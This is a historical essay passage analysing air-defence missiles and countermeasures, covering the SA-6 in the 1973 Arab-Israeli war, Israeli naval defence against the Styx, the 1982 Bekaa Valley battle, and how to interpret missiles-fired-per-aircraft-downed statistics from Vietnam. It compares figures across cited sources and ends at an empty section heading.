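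According to the CIA's study *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), Israel had spent years developing electronic countermeasures against the SA-2 and SA-3 but had none for two newer Soviet missiles, the SA-7 and SA-6. The SA-7 was a shoulder-fired, heat-seeking missile, and the SA-6 had never been used in combat before.

### What was new about the SA-6

Unlike the SA-2, the SA-6 had a seeker in its nose. A radar on the ground kept a continuous beam on the aircraft, and the seeker followed the reflection. Engineers call this semi-active homing because the missile receives the reflection but transmits nothing to find its target.

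The SA-6's seeker made some familiar countermeasures useless. Beacon jamming, which had worked against the SA-2, couldn't mislead a missile that homed on the aircraft itself. A jammer also couldn't give a false range by delaying the radar's pulses, because the radar used a continuous beam. This type of seeker picks out its target mainly by the frequency shift caused by the aircraft's speed, so a deception jammer has to imitate that shift in the right frequency band.

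Noise could still hide the echo. The formula given earlier for the ratio of jamming to echo applies here too, with R as the distance between the ground radar and the aircraft. The missile's distance from the aircraft drops out, because the echo and the noise both come from the aircraft and weaken equally on their way to the seeker. But noise from the aircraft is dangerous to use if the seeker can home on jamming, because it gives the seeker a stronger signal to follow than the echo.

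The SA-6 was also harder to find. Tracked vehicles carried its missiles, so a battery could move more easily than one with SA-2s or SA-3s. Aerial photographs of its position soon went out of date.

Finally, the SA-6 was one part of a larger air-defense system. The CIA counted about 30 SA-2, 20 SA-3 and 10 SA-6 units in a belt along the canal, with more than 2,000 anti-aircraft guns among them. Their radars used so many frequency bands that no fighter could carry jammers for all of them. The weapons also protected one another. Meyer's *Missiles and Aircraft (Part 3)*, a South African officer's account from 1979, explains how the SA-6 worked with the ZSU-23-4, a tracked vehicle with four radar-aimed 23 mm guns. Pilots dived steeply to avoid the missile or attack its launcher, which brought them within about 2 km of the guns, the range at which the guns were deadliest.

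Meyer repeats another analyst's estimate that the ZSU-23-4 caused 43 per cent of Israeli combat losses and the SA-6 29 per cent. The CIA's figures give the guns a smaller share, with 31 aircraft lost to guns of all types and 40 to the three larger missiles. Neither set of figures is enough to determine how dangerous the SA-6 was, because some of the pilots shot down by guns had come within range only because they were avoiding a missile.

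### What the Israeli aircraft lacked

The most detailed account of Israel's equipment comes from Doyle (2019), in *The Yom Kippur War and the Shaping of the United States Air Force*. Doyle, an RAF officer, used declassified reports by American teams who went to Israel just after the war. They found these gaps:

- **Warning receivers.** Israel had only 30 radar warning receivers for its Skyhawks, the light attack aircraft that did much of the bombing. It had 230 Skyhawks on the second day of the war, so about seven in eight flew without one.
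- **Chaff.** One version of the Skyhawk, the A-4H, had no chaff dispenser. More A-4Hs were lost than any other version, which the American team thought "may be significant". Doyle doesn't say how many of each version flew, so the A-4H may simply have been the most common.
- **Jamming.** The Americans offered a setting for Israel's jamming pods that they hoped would distract the SA-6's seeker. The Israelis left it switched off for fear that the missile would home on the jamming.
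- **Training.** A Pentagon report to Congress in December 1974 found that the Israeli air force had not trained its people to use the American countermeasures equipment.

The decision about the pods was reasonable given how little was known. American crews had not faced the SA-6 over Vietnam, so the United States had no combat evidence that the setting worked. Only a test against the missile or its captured parts could have shown whether the jamming would protect a pilot or reveal his position.

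Chaff deserved more attention than it got, because it may sometimes have worked against the SA-6. Israeli pilots told the Americans that the missiles had followed the chaff instead of their aircraft. If the pilots were right, the CIA's statement that Israel had no countermeasure against the SA-6 is slightly too strong. Israel did lack a jammer for it, and many Israeli aircraft couldn't carry chaff.

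Israel also had some equipment for attacking or jamming the batteries. It owned 145 Shrike anti-radiation missiles and fired 197 during the war, including some from an American airlift. Meyer writes in *Missiles and Aircraft*, the next part of his series, that the Shrike arrived only in the last week, but Doyle's stock figures, which come from the American team, are better evidence. Helicopters carrying jammers worked well against the search radars of the SA-2 and SA-3 when the helicopters flew close enough. Other helicopters watched for SA-6 launches and warned pilots by radio, but the missile usually arrived within seconds.

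### The plan that came apart

Israel had planned to destroy the missile batteries at the start of a war. Bolia writes in *Overreliance on Technology in Warfare* that these plans assumed a first strike, because military intelligence had guaranteed at least 48 hours' notice of an Arab attack. The warning came only at the last minute, and the government then decided against striking first, partly because it believed American support depended on Israel not starting the war.

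Israeli doctrine called for destroying enemy air defences before supporting ground troops. But by the afternoon of 6 October, troops on both fronts urgently needed help. Binyamin Peled, the head of the air force, later told the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, that his crews had to do everything in reverse order.

On 7 October, the Israeli air force began a planned attack on the Egyptian defences. It had bombed airfields and some gun sites when commanders sent the aircraft north to stop the Syrians, leaving the Egyptian missiles untouched. The crews then attacked the Syrian batteries without up-to-date positions for the SA-6s and without the jamming helicopters, which were in the south and couldn't get back in time. They destroyed one battery and lost six Phantoms, Israel's heaviest strike aircraft.

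At dawn that day, an infantry commander on the Golan Heights had called for air support and watched Syrian missiles shoot down all four Skyhawks that came. A second flight lost two more, and he didn't ask for air support again.

The American team's figures, as Doyle gives them, show how the losses changed. The CIA's figures, which divide the war by front, show where.

| Aircraft or front | Dates in October | Sorties | Lost | Loss rate | Source |
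|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom | 7 | 187 | 7 | 3.7% | Doyle |
| Skyhawk | 7 | 278 | 10 | 3.6% | Doyle |
| Phantom | 15–19 | 890 | 2 | 0.22% | Doyle |
| Skyhawk | 15–19 | 947 | 9 | 0.95% | Doyle |
| Egyptian front, all types | 6–9 | 1,897 | 32 | 1.7% | CIA |
| Egyptian front, all types | 10–24 | about 6,500 | 19 | 0.29% | CIA |
| Syrian front, all types | 6–24 | about 2,800 | 51 | 1.8% | CIA |

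A loss rate of 3.7 per cent per sortie is below Bomber Command's limit of 5 per cent, but Israel's 85 Phantoms each flew more than twice a day. At that rate, an aircraft would have had about a 68 per cent chance of surviving ten sorties, so the force would have lost nearly a third of its Phantoms in under five days.

The later Phantom loss rate was two in 890 sorties, or 0.22 per cent, which makes the fall nearly seventeenfold. Doyle rounds the rate to 0.3 per cent and describes the fall as roughly tenfold. But the count of two may be too low, because the CIA lists seven Phantoms lost on the Egyptian front alone on 14, 15 and 17–20 October. Both counts can be right only if at least five of those seven were lost on the 14th or the 20th. Doyle also reports that Israel lost only four aircraft over Sinai between 16 October and the end of the war, while the CIA lists six lost on 18 October alone.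 The loss rate clearly fell, but the Phantom figures probably overstate the fall.

### Why the losses fell

On the Egyptian front, Israeli aircraft losses dropped before Israel had broken the missile belt. For four days, Israeli crews had been trying to cut the bridges the Egyptian army was using to cross the canal. The Egyptians had expected this and defended the bridges heavily. On 10 October the Israelis stopped attacking the bridges, and from then on they lost about a sixth as many aircraft per sortie. They mostly flew along the edges of the defended area or around it to targets deeper in Egypt.

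Pilots also found they could cope with the defences by staying above about 3,000 metres (10,000 feet). There the guns couldn't reach them, their jamming gave reasonable protection against the SA-2 and SA-3, and they had time to see an SA-6 coming and turn away. But they couldn't bomb accurately from that height, so much of the protection the missiles gave didn't depend on hitting aircraft, as had been the case over North Vietnam.

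Ground forces then restored much of the aircraft's usefulness. On 14 October, Egyptian tanks advanced beyond the cover of their missiles, and Israeli ground and air attacks destroyed at least 200 of them. Two days later, Israeli troops began crossing the canal westward. One of their commanders, Avraham Adan, asked for air support against a fortified position but learned that nearby missile batteries made it impossible, so he proposed attacking the batteries with tanks. The tanks destroyed one site, the Egyptians pulled other batteries back, and aircraft helped him attack the position the next day.

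The CIA's figures fit this account. Israel suffered 80 per cent of its aircraft losses on the Egyptian front during the first 54 per cent of its strike sorties there. Over the remaining 46 per cent, it lost less than a third as many aircraft per strike sortie.

There was no such improvement over Syria, where Israeli tanks didn't overrun the missile belt. By the end of 13 October, Israel had flown about 84 per cent of its strike sorties on that front and suffered about 84 per cent of its losses there, so the loss rate per sortie was about the same afterwards as before. On 17 October, Skyhawks flew 155 sorties against Egypt without loss, while two of the nine sent against Syria did not return. Skyhawks flew only four more sorties over Syria in the next three days.

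Syria had fewer missile units than Egypt, about 37 compared with 130, yet it shot down the same number of Israeli aircraft in a third as many Israeli sorties. The CIA found no difference in equipment or training that would explain this. Syria's missiles covered about half the area that Egypt's did, and Israeli aircraft had to fly into that area because the Syrian army was close to Israeli towns. The loss rate depended on how badly Israel needed to hit a target, as well as on its ability to jam the radars.

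### The navy and the Styx

A Soviet missile had also surprised the Israeli navy in 1967, when Egyptian boats fired four Styx anti-ship missiles at the destroyer *Eilat*. Three hit, and the ship sank. The Styx flew like a small aircraft and used its own radar to home in on its target. In a later war between India and Pakistan, eight out of nine Styx missiles hit.

Israel decided that large ships stood no chance against it and bought small, fast boats instead. They carried an Israeli missile with no more than half the range of the Styx, so a crew had to survive the enemy's first shots before they could fire back. The navy built its tactics around that problem:

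1. A receiver on the boat detected the enemy's search radar and told the crew that the enemy could see them.
2. The boat's own radar tracked the incoming missile.
3. When the missile was 10 to 15 km away, the crew fired chaff rockets across its path to draw its radar away.
4. The boat turned towards the missile at full speed. From the front it gave a smaller echo, which a radar-absorbing coating reduced further.
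5. If the missile kept coming, the crew fired more chaff off to one side and shot at the missile with guns.

In 1973, Egyptian and Syrian crews fired about 50 Styx missiles (Bolia gives 52) and none hit. According to the CIA, the Egyptians and Syrians lost eight missile boats and four other vessels, while one Israeli boat suffered slight damage. The crews made the Israelis' job easier by leaving their radars on and talking freely on the radio. They also fired from maximum range, which gave the Israeli boats the most time to react, and then typically ran for harbour. So the result is not a pure test of the countermeasures, but the drop from 11 hits in 13 shots to none in about 50 is too large for the opponents' timidity alone to explain.

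The CIA held up the navy as an example of what the rest of the Israeli forces should have done. The comparison is a little unfair to the air force. The navy had six years to prepare for a missile that had already sunk one of its ships, and its enemies were still using that missile in 1973. Israeli airmen had also had some success against the SA-2 and SA-3, but their enemies then acquired the SA-6, which the airmen had not fought before.

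### Surprise, complacency or bad timing?

Each of the usual explanations accounts for part of the failure. Israel seems to have lacked a jammer for the SA-6 because the missile was a real technical surprise. Egypt and Syria received 25 battalions of SA-6s in 1972 and 1973, so Israel had at most about two years' notice that it would face them and no recordings from combat. The Americans had needed 15 months to field workable jamming pods against the SA-2, even though that missile was being fired at them throughout.

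Complacency explains the missing warning receivers and chaff dispensers, and the lack of training, better than the SA-6's novelty does. These measures would have helped against any radar-guided missile, and Israel knew in 1970 that it would face more of them. After its overwhelming success in 1967, Israel expected its air force to defend the country, support the army and make up for a shortage of artillery, all at once. The CIA also thought that Israel had grown complacent about Arab progress in electronic warfare, although it based this on what it called "very sketchy reporting".

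Bolia mainly blames doctrine. He argues that the air force knew about the missile umbrella and had worked out ways to deal with it, but that all of them depended on striking first. The failed attack in Syria partly supports him. With two days' notice, planners could have taken new photographs and put the jamming helicopters in the right place, which would probably have reduced the losses. But the SA-6s could have moved after the photographs were taken, and the crews would still have had no jammer for them. Israel had seen much of the umbrella in the War of Attrition, and Bolia doesn't separate out the part that was new.

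The CIA concluded that electronic warfare made no major difference to the outcome of the war. Tanks and infantry decided most of the fighting on land, and the navy's success had little effect on the rest of the war, so the conclusion is easy to accept for the jamming that took place. I find it less convincing when applied to the countermeasures Israel lacked. In the same study, the CIA credited the Arab air defences with keeping the canal bridges working and sparing the Egyptian army the kind of damage it had suffered in 1967. It also noted that Israel's loss rate was lower than in 1967, when the Arab defences were much weaker, and argued that air defences exist to protect troops and shoot down aircraft only as a means to that end. By that standard, a working countermeasure in the first four days might have mattered a great deal, but the CIA did not estimate its effect.

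If Israel had lost aircraft over the Egyptian front at the later rate from the beginning, it would have lost roughly 5 or 6 by 9 October instead of 32. The SA-6 accounts for only part of the difference of about 26 aircraft, which also reflects the decision to attack the bridges and the losses to every other weapon around them. The figure leaves out the bombing that pilots did badly or not at all.

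Time was the larger problem, because the 1973 war lasted less than three weeks, while the war in Vietnam went on long enough for each side to wait for new equipment. Israel had to fight with the electronics it already had, plus whatever the Americans could fly in, and compensate with changed tactics and tanks. In November, after the ceasefire, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, told visiting American congressmen that he still had "no good answer now to the SA-6".

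## How did Israel win the next round in the Bekaa Valley, and did the win last?

Two months after Elazar's admission, the Israeli air force completed a written review of the 1973 war. David Ivry, in *The Air Arm during the Lebanon War 1982*, recalls that before 1973 the air force had improved its tactics and jamming but had made little progress on weapons for destroying missile batteries. He describes the review's recommendation as a "system" in which intelligence, communications, command, training and weapons would all work together, rather than a single such weapon. Ivry took command of the air force in 1977 and still commanded it when it first used that system in a war.

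The Bekaa Valley is in eastern Lebanon, next to the Syrian border. Syrian fighters had repeatedly lost to Israeli ones over Lebanon, and Ivry thinks this is why Syria turned to missiles there. On 28 April 1981 Israel shot down two Syrian helicopters, and the next day Syria moved three SA-6 batteries into the valley. Diplomats calmed the crisis, but the missiles stayed and Syria added more. On 6 June 1982 Israel invaded Lebanon to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organization, whose forces had been shelling northern Israel. As Israeli troops advanced, the aircraft supporting them came closer to the missiles' range.

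### A year of watching

Israel has never published a full account of the attack. The most detailed reconstruction is *The Bekaa Valley* (Clary, 1988), which a US Air Force major wrote using only open sources. According to Clary, small Israeli drones flew over the valley long before the invasion. Some carried television and panoramic cameras that located each battery, and others carried receivers that recorded the radars' signals. The Syrians made this easier by switching their radars on often and by using more of them than they needed when they practised. The Israelis learned from the recordings which frequencies to jam and which signals their anti-radiation missiles should follow.

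Israeli crews also rehearsed against mock missile sites in the Negev desert as part of a series of large exercises on the northern border. The Syrians and Palestinians reacted to the first five exercises as if each might be an invasion, but they had largely stopped reacting by the ninth, which was the invasion.

On the night of 7 June, Syria moved five more SA-6 batteries from the Golan Heights into the valley, bringing the total to 19. Ivry had heard that changes were coming and had argued successfully for a day's delay. The move reassured him that Syria didn't want a wider war, since it weakened the defences on the road to Damascus. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002), which draws on an interview with Ivry, drones spotted the five batteries on 8 June and he added them to the plan the next morning.

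### The attack on the batteries

The attack began at 14:00 on 9 June. Syrian controllers immediately ordered their patrolling fighters to land, and Ivry says they had all landed within five minutes. He believes the controllers wanted the missile crews free to fire at anything in the air without first checking whose it was.

Israel first sent its usual slow drones, then faster unmanned decoys, launched from aircraft and from the ground, that looked like attacking aircraft on radar. They came from the direction of the afternoon sun, so the Syrians couldn't easily aim by eye and had to switch on their radars. In Clary's reconstruction, the missile crews fired most of their ready missiles at the decoys. The Israelis used receivers aboard a Boeing 707 to confirm that the radars were transmitting and the crews were reloading.

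Israeli crews in the 707, helicopters, ground stations and attacking aircraft then jammed the radars. Rockets spread chaff, and artillery gunners shelled the sites, using pictures from the drones to correct their aim. Ivry says the air force used twice as much chaff as its analysts thought necessary, and doubled the number and power of its jammers. He wanted a wide margin after the "trauma" of 1973.

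Phantoms fired Shrike and Standard anti-radiation missiles at the radars. Crews in North Vietnam had often saved their radars from these missiles by switching them off, and some of the Syrians did the same. This helped them much less, because the Israelis already knew where the batteries were and could bomb a silent radar as easily as an active one. Strike aircraft came in low from several directions and attacked the remaining vehicles and launchers. The Syrians lit fires to hide the sites with smoke, but they started too late, and the smoke marked the targets. They also kept launching missiles without radar guidance, but these hit nothing.

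Accounts differ on the use of laser-guided bombs. *The Bekaa Valley Air Battle, June 1982*, a 1989 article by Hurley, a US Air Force Academy cadet, describes drones marking the sites with lasers for guided bombs. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that his crews did not use laser-guided bombs in the main attack because they were too slow, although aircraft could return with them after a battery had stopped working. Ivry ran the operation, so he is the better witness on this point.

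Ivry also admits to misleading people about the E-2C, an aircraft with a large radar that watched for Syrian fighters and directed Israeli ones towards them. Both American studies give it much of the credit, but he says Israel publicised its success as a cover story for other things its air force had done, which he doesn't disclose. The E-2C was designed for use over the sea and had many difficulties over land, and Israel later tried hard to sell it. It did send its radar picture to Ivry's command post, so it was of some use, but accounts written in the 1980s probably overrate it.

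### Fighters without controllers

About 20 minutes into the attack, the Syrians sent their fighters back up to protect the batteries. Syrian pilots depended on ground controllers who watched the radar and told them where to fly. By then Israel had destroyed the radars in Lebanon, and the fighters flew too low for radars in Syria to guide them. Israeli jamming also disrupted the pilots' radio link to the controllers. The National Interest's *How Israeli F-15s and F-16s Decimated the Syrian Air Force 88-13* includes a Syrian recollection of heavy jamming of both the radars and the link to ground control.

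The Syrian fighters arrived in small groups three to five minutes apart, all by the same route. Ivry sent in four fighters at a time, partly so that they wouldn't shoot at each other, and each fight lasted only a minute or two. Israeli pilots also had advantages that didn't depend on jamming. Their newest heat-seeking missile could hit an aircraft from any direction, while the Syrians had to get behind their targets. The warning receivers on the Syrian fighters covered only the nose and tail, according to Hurley, so the Israelis attacked from the side.

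Israel protected its communications with radios that changed frequency in a pattern that looked random. By the time a Syrian operator had found the frequency and started to jam it, the radio had moved to another. Israel also jammed Syrian communications, but it couldn't listen to a channel while jamming it. Ivry told Air & Space Forces Magazine that commanders had to decide when to jam and when to listen.

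### The count

Another chapter of *Airpower in 20th Century*, the book that contains Ivry's account, gives the highest total for Syrian aircraft. The main figures follow.

| Source | Missile batteries destroyed | Syrian aircraft lost in the first air battle | Syrian aircraft lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clary | 17 of 19 | 23 | 85 by the end of the operation |
| Hurley | 17 on 9 June, 2 on 10 June | 29 | at least 87 by the end of July |
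| Air & Space Forces Magazine | 19 within two hours | about 26 | 82 by the ceasefire on 11 June |
| Ivry | 13 confirmed twice, 6 confirmed once | 26 | not given |
| *Airpower in 20th Century*, second chapter | not given | not given | about 90 in three days of air combat, and 9 to anti-aircraft units |

Sources may disagree about how many batteries were destroyed partly because of the standard of proof. Israeli planners required two separate confirmations for each battery, because smoke or a bad camera angle could make a damaged site look destroyed. When Ivry called off the attack, 13 batteries had met that standard, the other six had one confirmation each, and no Syrian radar was transmitting. He stopped because of the growing risk that Israelis would shoot down their own aircraft. Some crews had to drop their unused bombs into the sea before landing.

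Israel lost no aircraft in the attack on the batteries or in air combat. Its losses through the end of July were a few helicopters, a reconnaissance Phantom, and a Skyhawk that Palestinian fighters shot down with an SA-7. But at the time, Syria's news agency reported that Syria had shot down 19 Israeli aircraft on 9 June and lost 14, and the Soviet military newspaper *Red Star* claimed that Israel had lost 67 in all. Hurley reports that the Syrian defence minister privately told President Assad that the missiles were "useless" and the Syrian air force was outclassed.

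### What decided the round

Very little of the equipment was new in principle. Over North Vietnam, American crews had used Shrikes, jammers, chaff and drones that lured radar operators into transmitting, and Israel itself had fired Shrikes in 1973. But the time between finding a battery and hitting it had shortened. In Vietnam it had been hours, and in 1973 Israeli crews had attacked the Syrian missiles without up-to-date positions. In 1982 Ivry could keep at least two drones over the valley at all times, sending live pictures to the command post. He also had three days of fighting in which to choose when to attack, which his predecessor had not had in 1973.

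The Syrians made this much easier. The SA-6 is a mobile system, but Clary found that Syrian crews had left their batteries dug in for more than a year. Hurley quotes the head of American military intelligence, who said the Syrians had put the radars in the valley instead of on the hills to avoid digging latrines. The general insisted that he was serious. Soviet doctrine would have served the Syrians better. In 1981, a Soviet military journal had advised air-defence crews to prepare alternative firing positions, move regularly and build dummy sites.

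Static positions don't fully explain the losses, though, because Israel also destroyed the five of the 19 batteries that had been in the valley for less than two days. A second encounter about two weeks later better shows how much moving helped. Syria moved new missiles into Lebanon, and one of its batteries, firing from inside Syria, shot down a Phantom. The crews hid their vehicles in villages. Israeli drones followed the vehicles and waited for them to come out, so that Israel could avoid bombing a populated place, and Ivry could pass a new position to a pilot within seconds. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he believed his crews had destroyed three of the four batteries. By moving, the Syrians managed to shoot down one Israeli aircraft for the loss of three batteries, whereas on 9 June they had lost 19 without shooting down any. They still lost most of the batteries because the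 drones could keep watching them.

A round can be won outright, at least locally. An attacker that has studied a defence for a year, knows where all its parts are and can choose when to attack may destroy it in an afternoon. We can infer much less about attackers without those advantages. Hurley points out that the valley and its surroundings were about the size of Luxembourg, that Israeli crews had flown over the area for years, and that they outnumbered the Syrian air force by about three to two. American pilots did not know East Germany that well. Ivry later called the lack of losses "mainly luck", given how many aircraft were fighting in so small a space.

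The first American air strike on Syrian forces in Lebanon, in 1983, "ended in disaster" while Israel seemed to be striking at will, according to Trench Art, a blog and so a fairly weak source. The contrast suggests that much depended on the attacker and that Syrian defences were still dangerous to others, though one failed raid doesn't show that the Syrians had found a countermeasure to Israel's methods.

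### Replies from Moscow and Damascus

The Soviet Union sent the first deputy commander of its air-defence forces to find out what had gone wrong. It then gave Syria short-range, vehicle-mounted SA-8 and SA-9 missiles and long-range SA-5s, along with 1,000 to 1,500 Soviet "advisers" to operate them. The Heritage Foundation's *As Israel and the Arabs Battle, Moscow Collects the Dividends*, a hawkish American commentary, described the SA-5s as a threat to Israel's control of the air in the region.

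These weapons were valuable because a long-range missile based in Syria could threaten the aircraft that circled at a distance to jam radars and direct fighters, much as the SA-2 had pushed the EB-66 away from Hanoi. Israel would also have had to risk killing Soviet soldiers to destroy it. The weapons did not make the SA-6 any harder to find or jam.

Soviet officers also studied the air battle in print. RAND's *Moscow's Lessons from the 1982 Lebanon Air War* examines a 1983 article about it in the Soviet air force's monthly journal. By the end of the decade, Soviet forces had missiles that were more mobile and harder to jam than those in the Bekaa. Hurley doesn't credit this to the shock of 1982, and new missiles usually take many years to develop, so work on some of them probably began before the battle.

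Syria responded by partly giving up the contest in the air. Ivry says that Syria's defence minister expected the next war to be fought with surface-to-surface missiles, and that Syria then began to buy Scuds. Better jamming of Syrian radars would not stop these missiles, which could hit Israeli territory without Syrian pilots having to fight Israeli ones.

On the evening of 9 June, Ivry briefed his predecessors, and one objected that a limited operation had exposed methods Israel might need in a full-scale war. The RAF had held back Window for a similar reason. Ivry had considered this problem before the attack. He defends his decision on the ground that Israel fought no major war between 1982 and 2010, which he attributes partly to deterrence. He may be right, but because of the long peace with Syria, the new Syrian defences never faced a comparable Israeli attack, so nobody can say how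 long the methods of 1982 would have kept working against them.

The closest parallel to the Bekaa battle came in 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days and faced a much more careful defender. Serbian crews had some of the same types of missile as the Syrians, including the SA-6, but they moved often and kept their radars off most of the time, and most of their SA-6 batteries survived. Soviet doctrine had recommended these tactics before the Bekaa battle, and North Vietnamese crews had worked them out for themselves in the 1960s. As in Vietnam, the tactics also made the missiles less effective, since a battery that rarely transmits can rarely aim. The Serbs shot down only two piloted aircraft, one of them an F-117 stealth aircraft, and couldn't stop the bombing. But NATO had to send jammers and aircraft with anti-radiation missiles along with its bombers until the end of the campaign,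 and most of its pilots bombed from above about 4,600 metres to stay out of reach of guns and shoulder-fired missiles.

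## What do missiles fired per aircraft downed tell us?

Writers on air warfare often judge who led a countermeasure cycle by the number of missiles the defenders fired for each aircraft they shot down. If crews fire 200 missiles and shoot down 10 aircraft, the ratio is 20, and each missile has on average a 1 in 20 chance of success. When the ratio rises, the attackers' jamming and tactics seem to be growing more effective, and when it falls, the missile crews seem to have found a way to counter them. Unlike a count of losses, the ratio can also be used to compare a busy month with a quiet one.

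### Two American series for the SA-2

Two sets of yearly figures circulate for the SA-2 over North Vietnam. Werrell's *Archie to SAM* gives only the ratios, credited to *Airpower in Three Wars* (1978, reprinted 2003) by General William Momyer, who had commanded the US Seventh Air Force during the war. The other set gives launches and losses separately. Secondhand sources credit it to the *Vietnam War Almanac* (1985) by Colonel Harry Summers, so its origin is less certain.

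| Year | Missiles per aircraft (Momyer) | Missiles launched (Summers) | Aircraft lost (Summers) | Missiles per aircraft (Summers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 18 | 194 | 11 | 18 |
| 1966 | 35 | 1,966 | 31 | 63 |
| 1967 | 57 | 3,202 | 96 | 33 |
| 1968 | 107 | 322 | 3 | 107 |
| 1972 | not given | 4,244 | 49 | 87 |

The two series agree for 1965 and 1968 but contradict each other for 1967. According to Momyer, each missile became less likely to bring down an aircraft that year, while Summers has it becoming nearly twice as likely.

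Dividing Summers's launches by Momyer's ratios gives 56 aircraft lost in 1966 and 56 in 1967, whereas Summers reports 31 and 96. So the two may well agree about launches and differ only about losses. If so, Momyer's ratios imply 126 losses over the four years, compared with Summers's 141. Werrell reports 115 to 128 losses up to the spring of 1968, which fits Momyer better. Momyer's series therefore looks safer, though the check isn't fully independent because all these totals may come from the same American records.

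A single figure for 1967 also combines two services with different equipment. The Air Force began using jamming pods as standard in January, and the Navy did not adopt them. Werrell reports that in one heavily defended region, Air Force units with pods lost five aircraft in the first nine months of the year, while the Navy lost about 20. Missiles' share of Air Force losses there fell from half in 1966 to about 16 per cent, while their share of Navy losses stayed at half. The yearly figure also does not show that missiles brought down eight aircraft carrying pods over four days in November.

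The 1968 figure rests on only three losses from 322 launches, so chance could have changed it a great deal. If every missile had the same probability of success, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for that probability runs from 0.19 to 2.7 per cent, or one aircraft for every 37 to 520 missiles. At any probability below that range, the chance of three or more losses would have been less than 1 in 40, and at any probability above it, so would the chance of three or fewer.

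Momyer's figure of 57 for 1967 lies well inside that range. If missiles had been as effective in 1968 as he says they were in 1967, the chance of three or fewer losses would still have been nearly one in five, so the jump from 57 to 107 is weak evidence of an American gain. If Summers's figure of 33 is used instead, the chance falls to a little over one in a hundred, and the gain looks real. Losses also come in clusters, as they did in November 1967, so the uncertainty is greater than this calculation suggests.

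### Claims, sightings and losses

The Vietnamese claimed to have fired about six missiles per aircraft downed. Wikipedia's *List of US aircraft losses to missiles during the Vietnam War*, a weak source, repeats a claim of 1,046 aircraft downed in 5,800 launches and lists 205 losses that the United States has confirmed.

The two sides counted different things. A missile crew that sees an explosion or loses an echo may claim a success, and several crews may claim the same aircraft. An air force knows which of its aircraft failed to return, though not always what hit them. But American crews had to count missile launches from the air, so several pilots could report the same missile and all of them could miss others. For the 11 nights of Linebacker II, Nalty's official history, *Tactics and Techniques of Electronic Warfare*, counts 882 missiles, while Werrell counts 1,285. Dividing by the 15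 B-52s shot down gives either 59 or 86 missiles per bomber.

Each side should know its own numbers best, so we can divide the missiles the Vietnamese say they fired by the 205 losses the Americans admit. This gives about 28 missiles per aircraft, lower than in either American series for any year after 1965. The estimate is rough because the 205 losses may include aircraft hit by other missiles, and the Vietnamese had a reason to understate how many missiles they used.

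Soviet officers repeated inflated claims even in private. The CIA's *Military Thought (USSR)* (1973) translates a secret 1967 article by General S. F. Vikhor, a deputy commander of the missile troops in Soviet air defence. He credited North Vietnam's missile crews with about 530 aircraft by September 1967, nearly four times Summers's count up to the end of that year. He gave a ratio of 1.25 missiles per aircraft downed for the crews' early period.

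### What moves the ratio besides countermeasures

Vikhor's article is more useful on how the crews used their missiles. At first, batteries moved around the country and ambushed aircraft, which surprised the pilots and, by his account, took very few missiles per aircraft downed. But in mid-1966, while more than half of the working batteries were away on ambushes, American aircraft bombed fuel tanks around Hanoi and Haiphong with little opposition. The North Vietnamese then concentrated their missiles around the two cities. Vikhor accepted that ambushes brought down slightly more aircraft, but he thought them dangerous because they left important targets exposed. In this case, ambushes had the better ratio of missiles to aircraft even though they defended the country less well.

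Poor coordination wasted missiles. In November 1966, six batteries fired 12 missiles at two reconnaissance drones. The first battery to fire destroyed both, and the others fired eight missiles at the falling wreckage. American loss totals probably leave out drones, in which case all 12 missiles count as misses. Dense raids made coordination harder. Vikhor found that when four or five aircraft arrived every minute, the crews' fire was about half as effective as it was against single aircraft and small groups. Attackers could therefore raise the number of missiles fired per aircraft downed just by sending more aircraft at once.

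Training and reliability also affect the ratio. *Surface to Air Missile Effectiveness in Past Conflicts* (Kopp, 2010) reports that the missile commander Zoltan Dani drilled his crew in a simulator for weeks before NATO bombed Serbia in 1999. His battery shot down an F-117 and an F-16 with a missile designed decades earlier. According to HistoryNet, 45 per cent of SA-2 launches failed. If those failures were malfunctions, better maintenance alone could have lowered the ratio considerably.

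The type of target can make more difference than any of these. Between late April and the start of September 1972, North Vietnamese troops fired 351 shoulder-fired SA-7 missiles at American aircraft. According to Werrell, they fired 1.8 missiles for each helicopter they shot down, 10 for each slow aeroplane and 135 for each F-4. Grounding the helicopters would have raised the overall ratio sharply without any new countermeasure.

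Missile supply also makes the ratio harder to interpret. The B-52s became safer late in Linebacker II as the missile crews fired fewer missiles, yet by Nalty's count the ratio improved slightly for the crews, from about 63 missiles per aircraft downed to 53.

The ratio is most useful when these other causes stay roughly the same. During Linebacker II, about 10 per cent of the missiles fired at one model of B-52 hit, and 3 per cent of those fired at another, according to Werrell. Both models flew in the same campaign against the same missile crews, but only half of the aircraft of the more vulnerable model had upgraded jammers. The comparison is imperfect because it depends on knowing which bomber each missile was aimed at, but it is better evidence of jamming's effect than a comparison between years.

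### What an air defence achieves without a hit

In 1973, Egypt shot down 0.61 Israeli aircraft for every 100 sorties, less than half Israel's loss rate in the 1967 war. The CIA called this record "dismal" but gave more weight to the damage the defences had prevented. Convoys stuck in traffic near the canal bridges often escaped attack. Israeli pilots almost entirely gave up napalm and strafing, which require long, low approaches. Unlike in 1967, photographs seldom showed roads lined with burnt vehicles, although this was partly because the Egyptian army was spread out in battle order instead of retreating along roads.

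The SA-2 had similar effects over North Vietnam. By Werrell's figures, guns caused 72 per cent of American aircraft losses there and missiles 19 per cent. Some of the aircraft lost to guns were flying low only to avoid missiles, and others were attacking missile sites. RealClearHistory's *'Take It Down!' and Wild Weasels in Vietnam* (2021) describes how dummy missiles lured aircraft towards hidden guns in the first raid on the sites, in July 1965. Missiles contributed to these losses, but the ratio of missiles fired to aircraft downed leaves them out.

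Aircraft that survive may also do less damage. Werrell cites an estimate that when pilots began bombing from greater heights to avoid gunfire, their average miss grew from under 300 feet to over 500. Against a small target, the chance of a hit falls roughly with the square of the miss distance, so they would have needed nearly three times as many bombs. If a pilot drops his bombs early to dodge a missile, the statistics show only that the missile missed. They also leave out attacks that commanders never ordered, such as the raids Israel might have kept flying against the canal bridges if it hadn't given up on them in 1973.

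The number of sorties flown per aircraft lost reflects losses from every cause, including guns and fighters. *Rolling Thunder to Linebacker* (White, 2014) finds that American aircraft flew 591 sorties over North Vietnam for each loss in 1967 and 777 in the main bombing campaign of 1972. John T. Smith had earlier calculated 650 and 555, so the two disagree about whether flying there had become safer. Neither sorties per loss nor missiles fired per aircraft downed shows how many bombs reached their targets.

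### What each side paid

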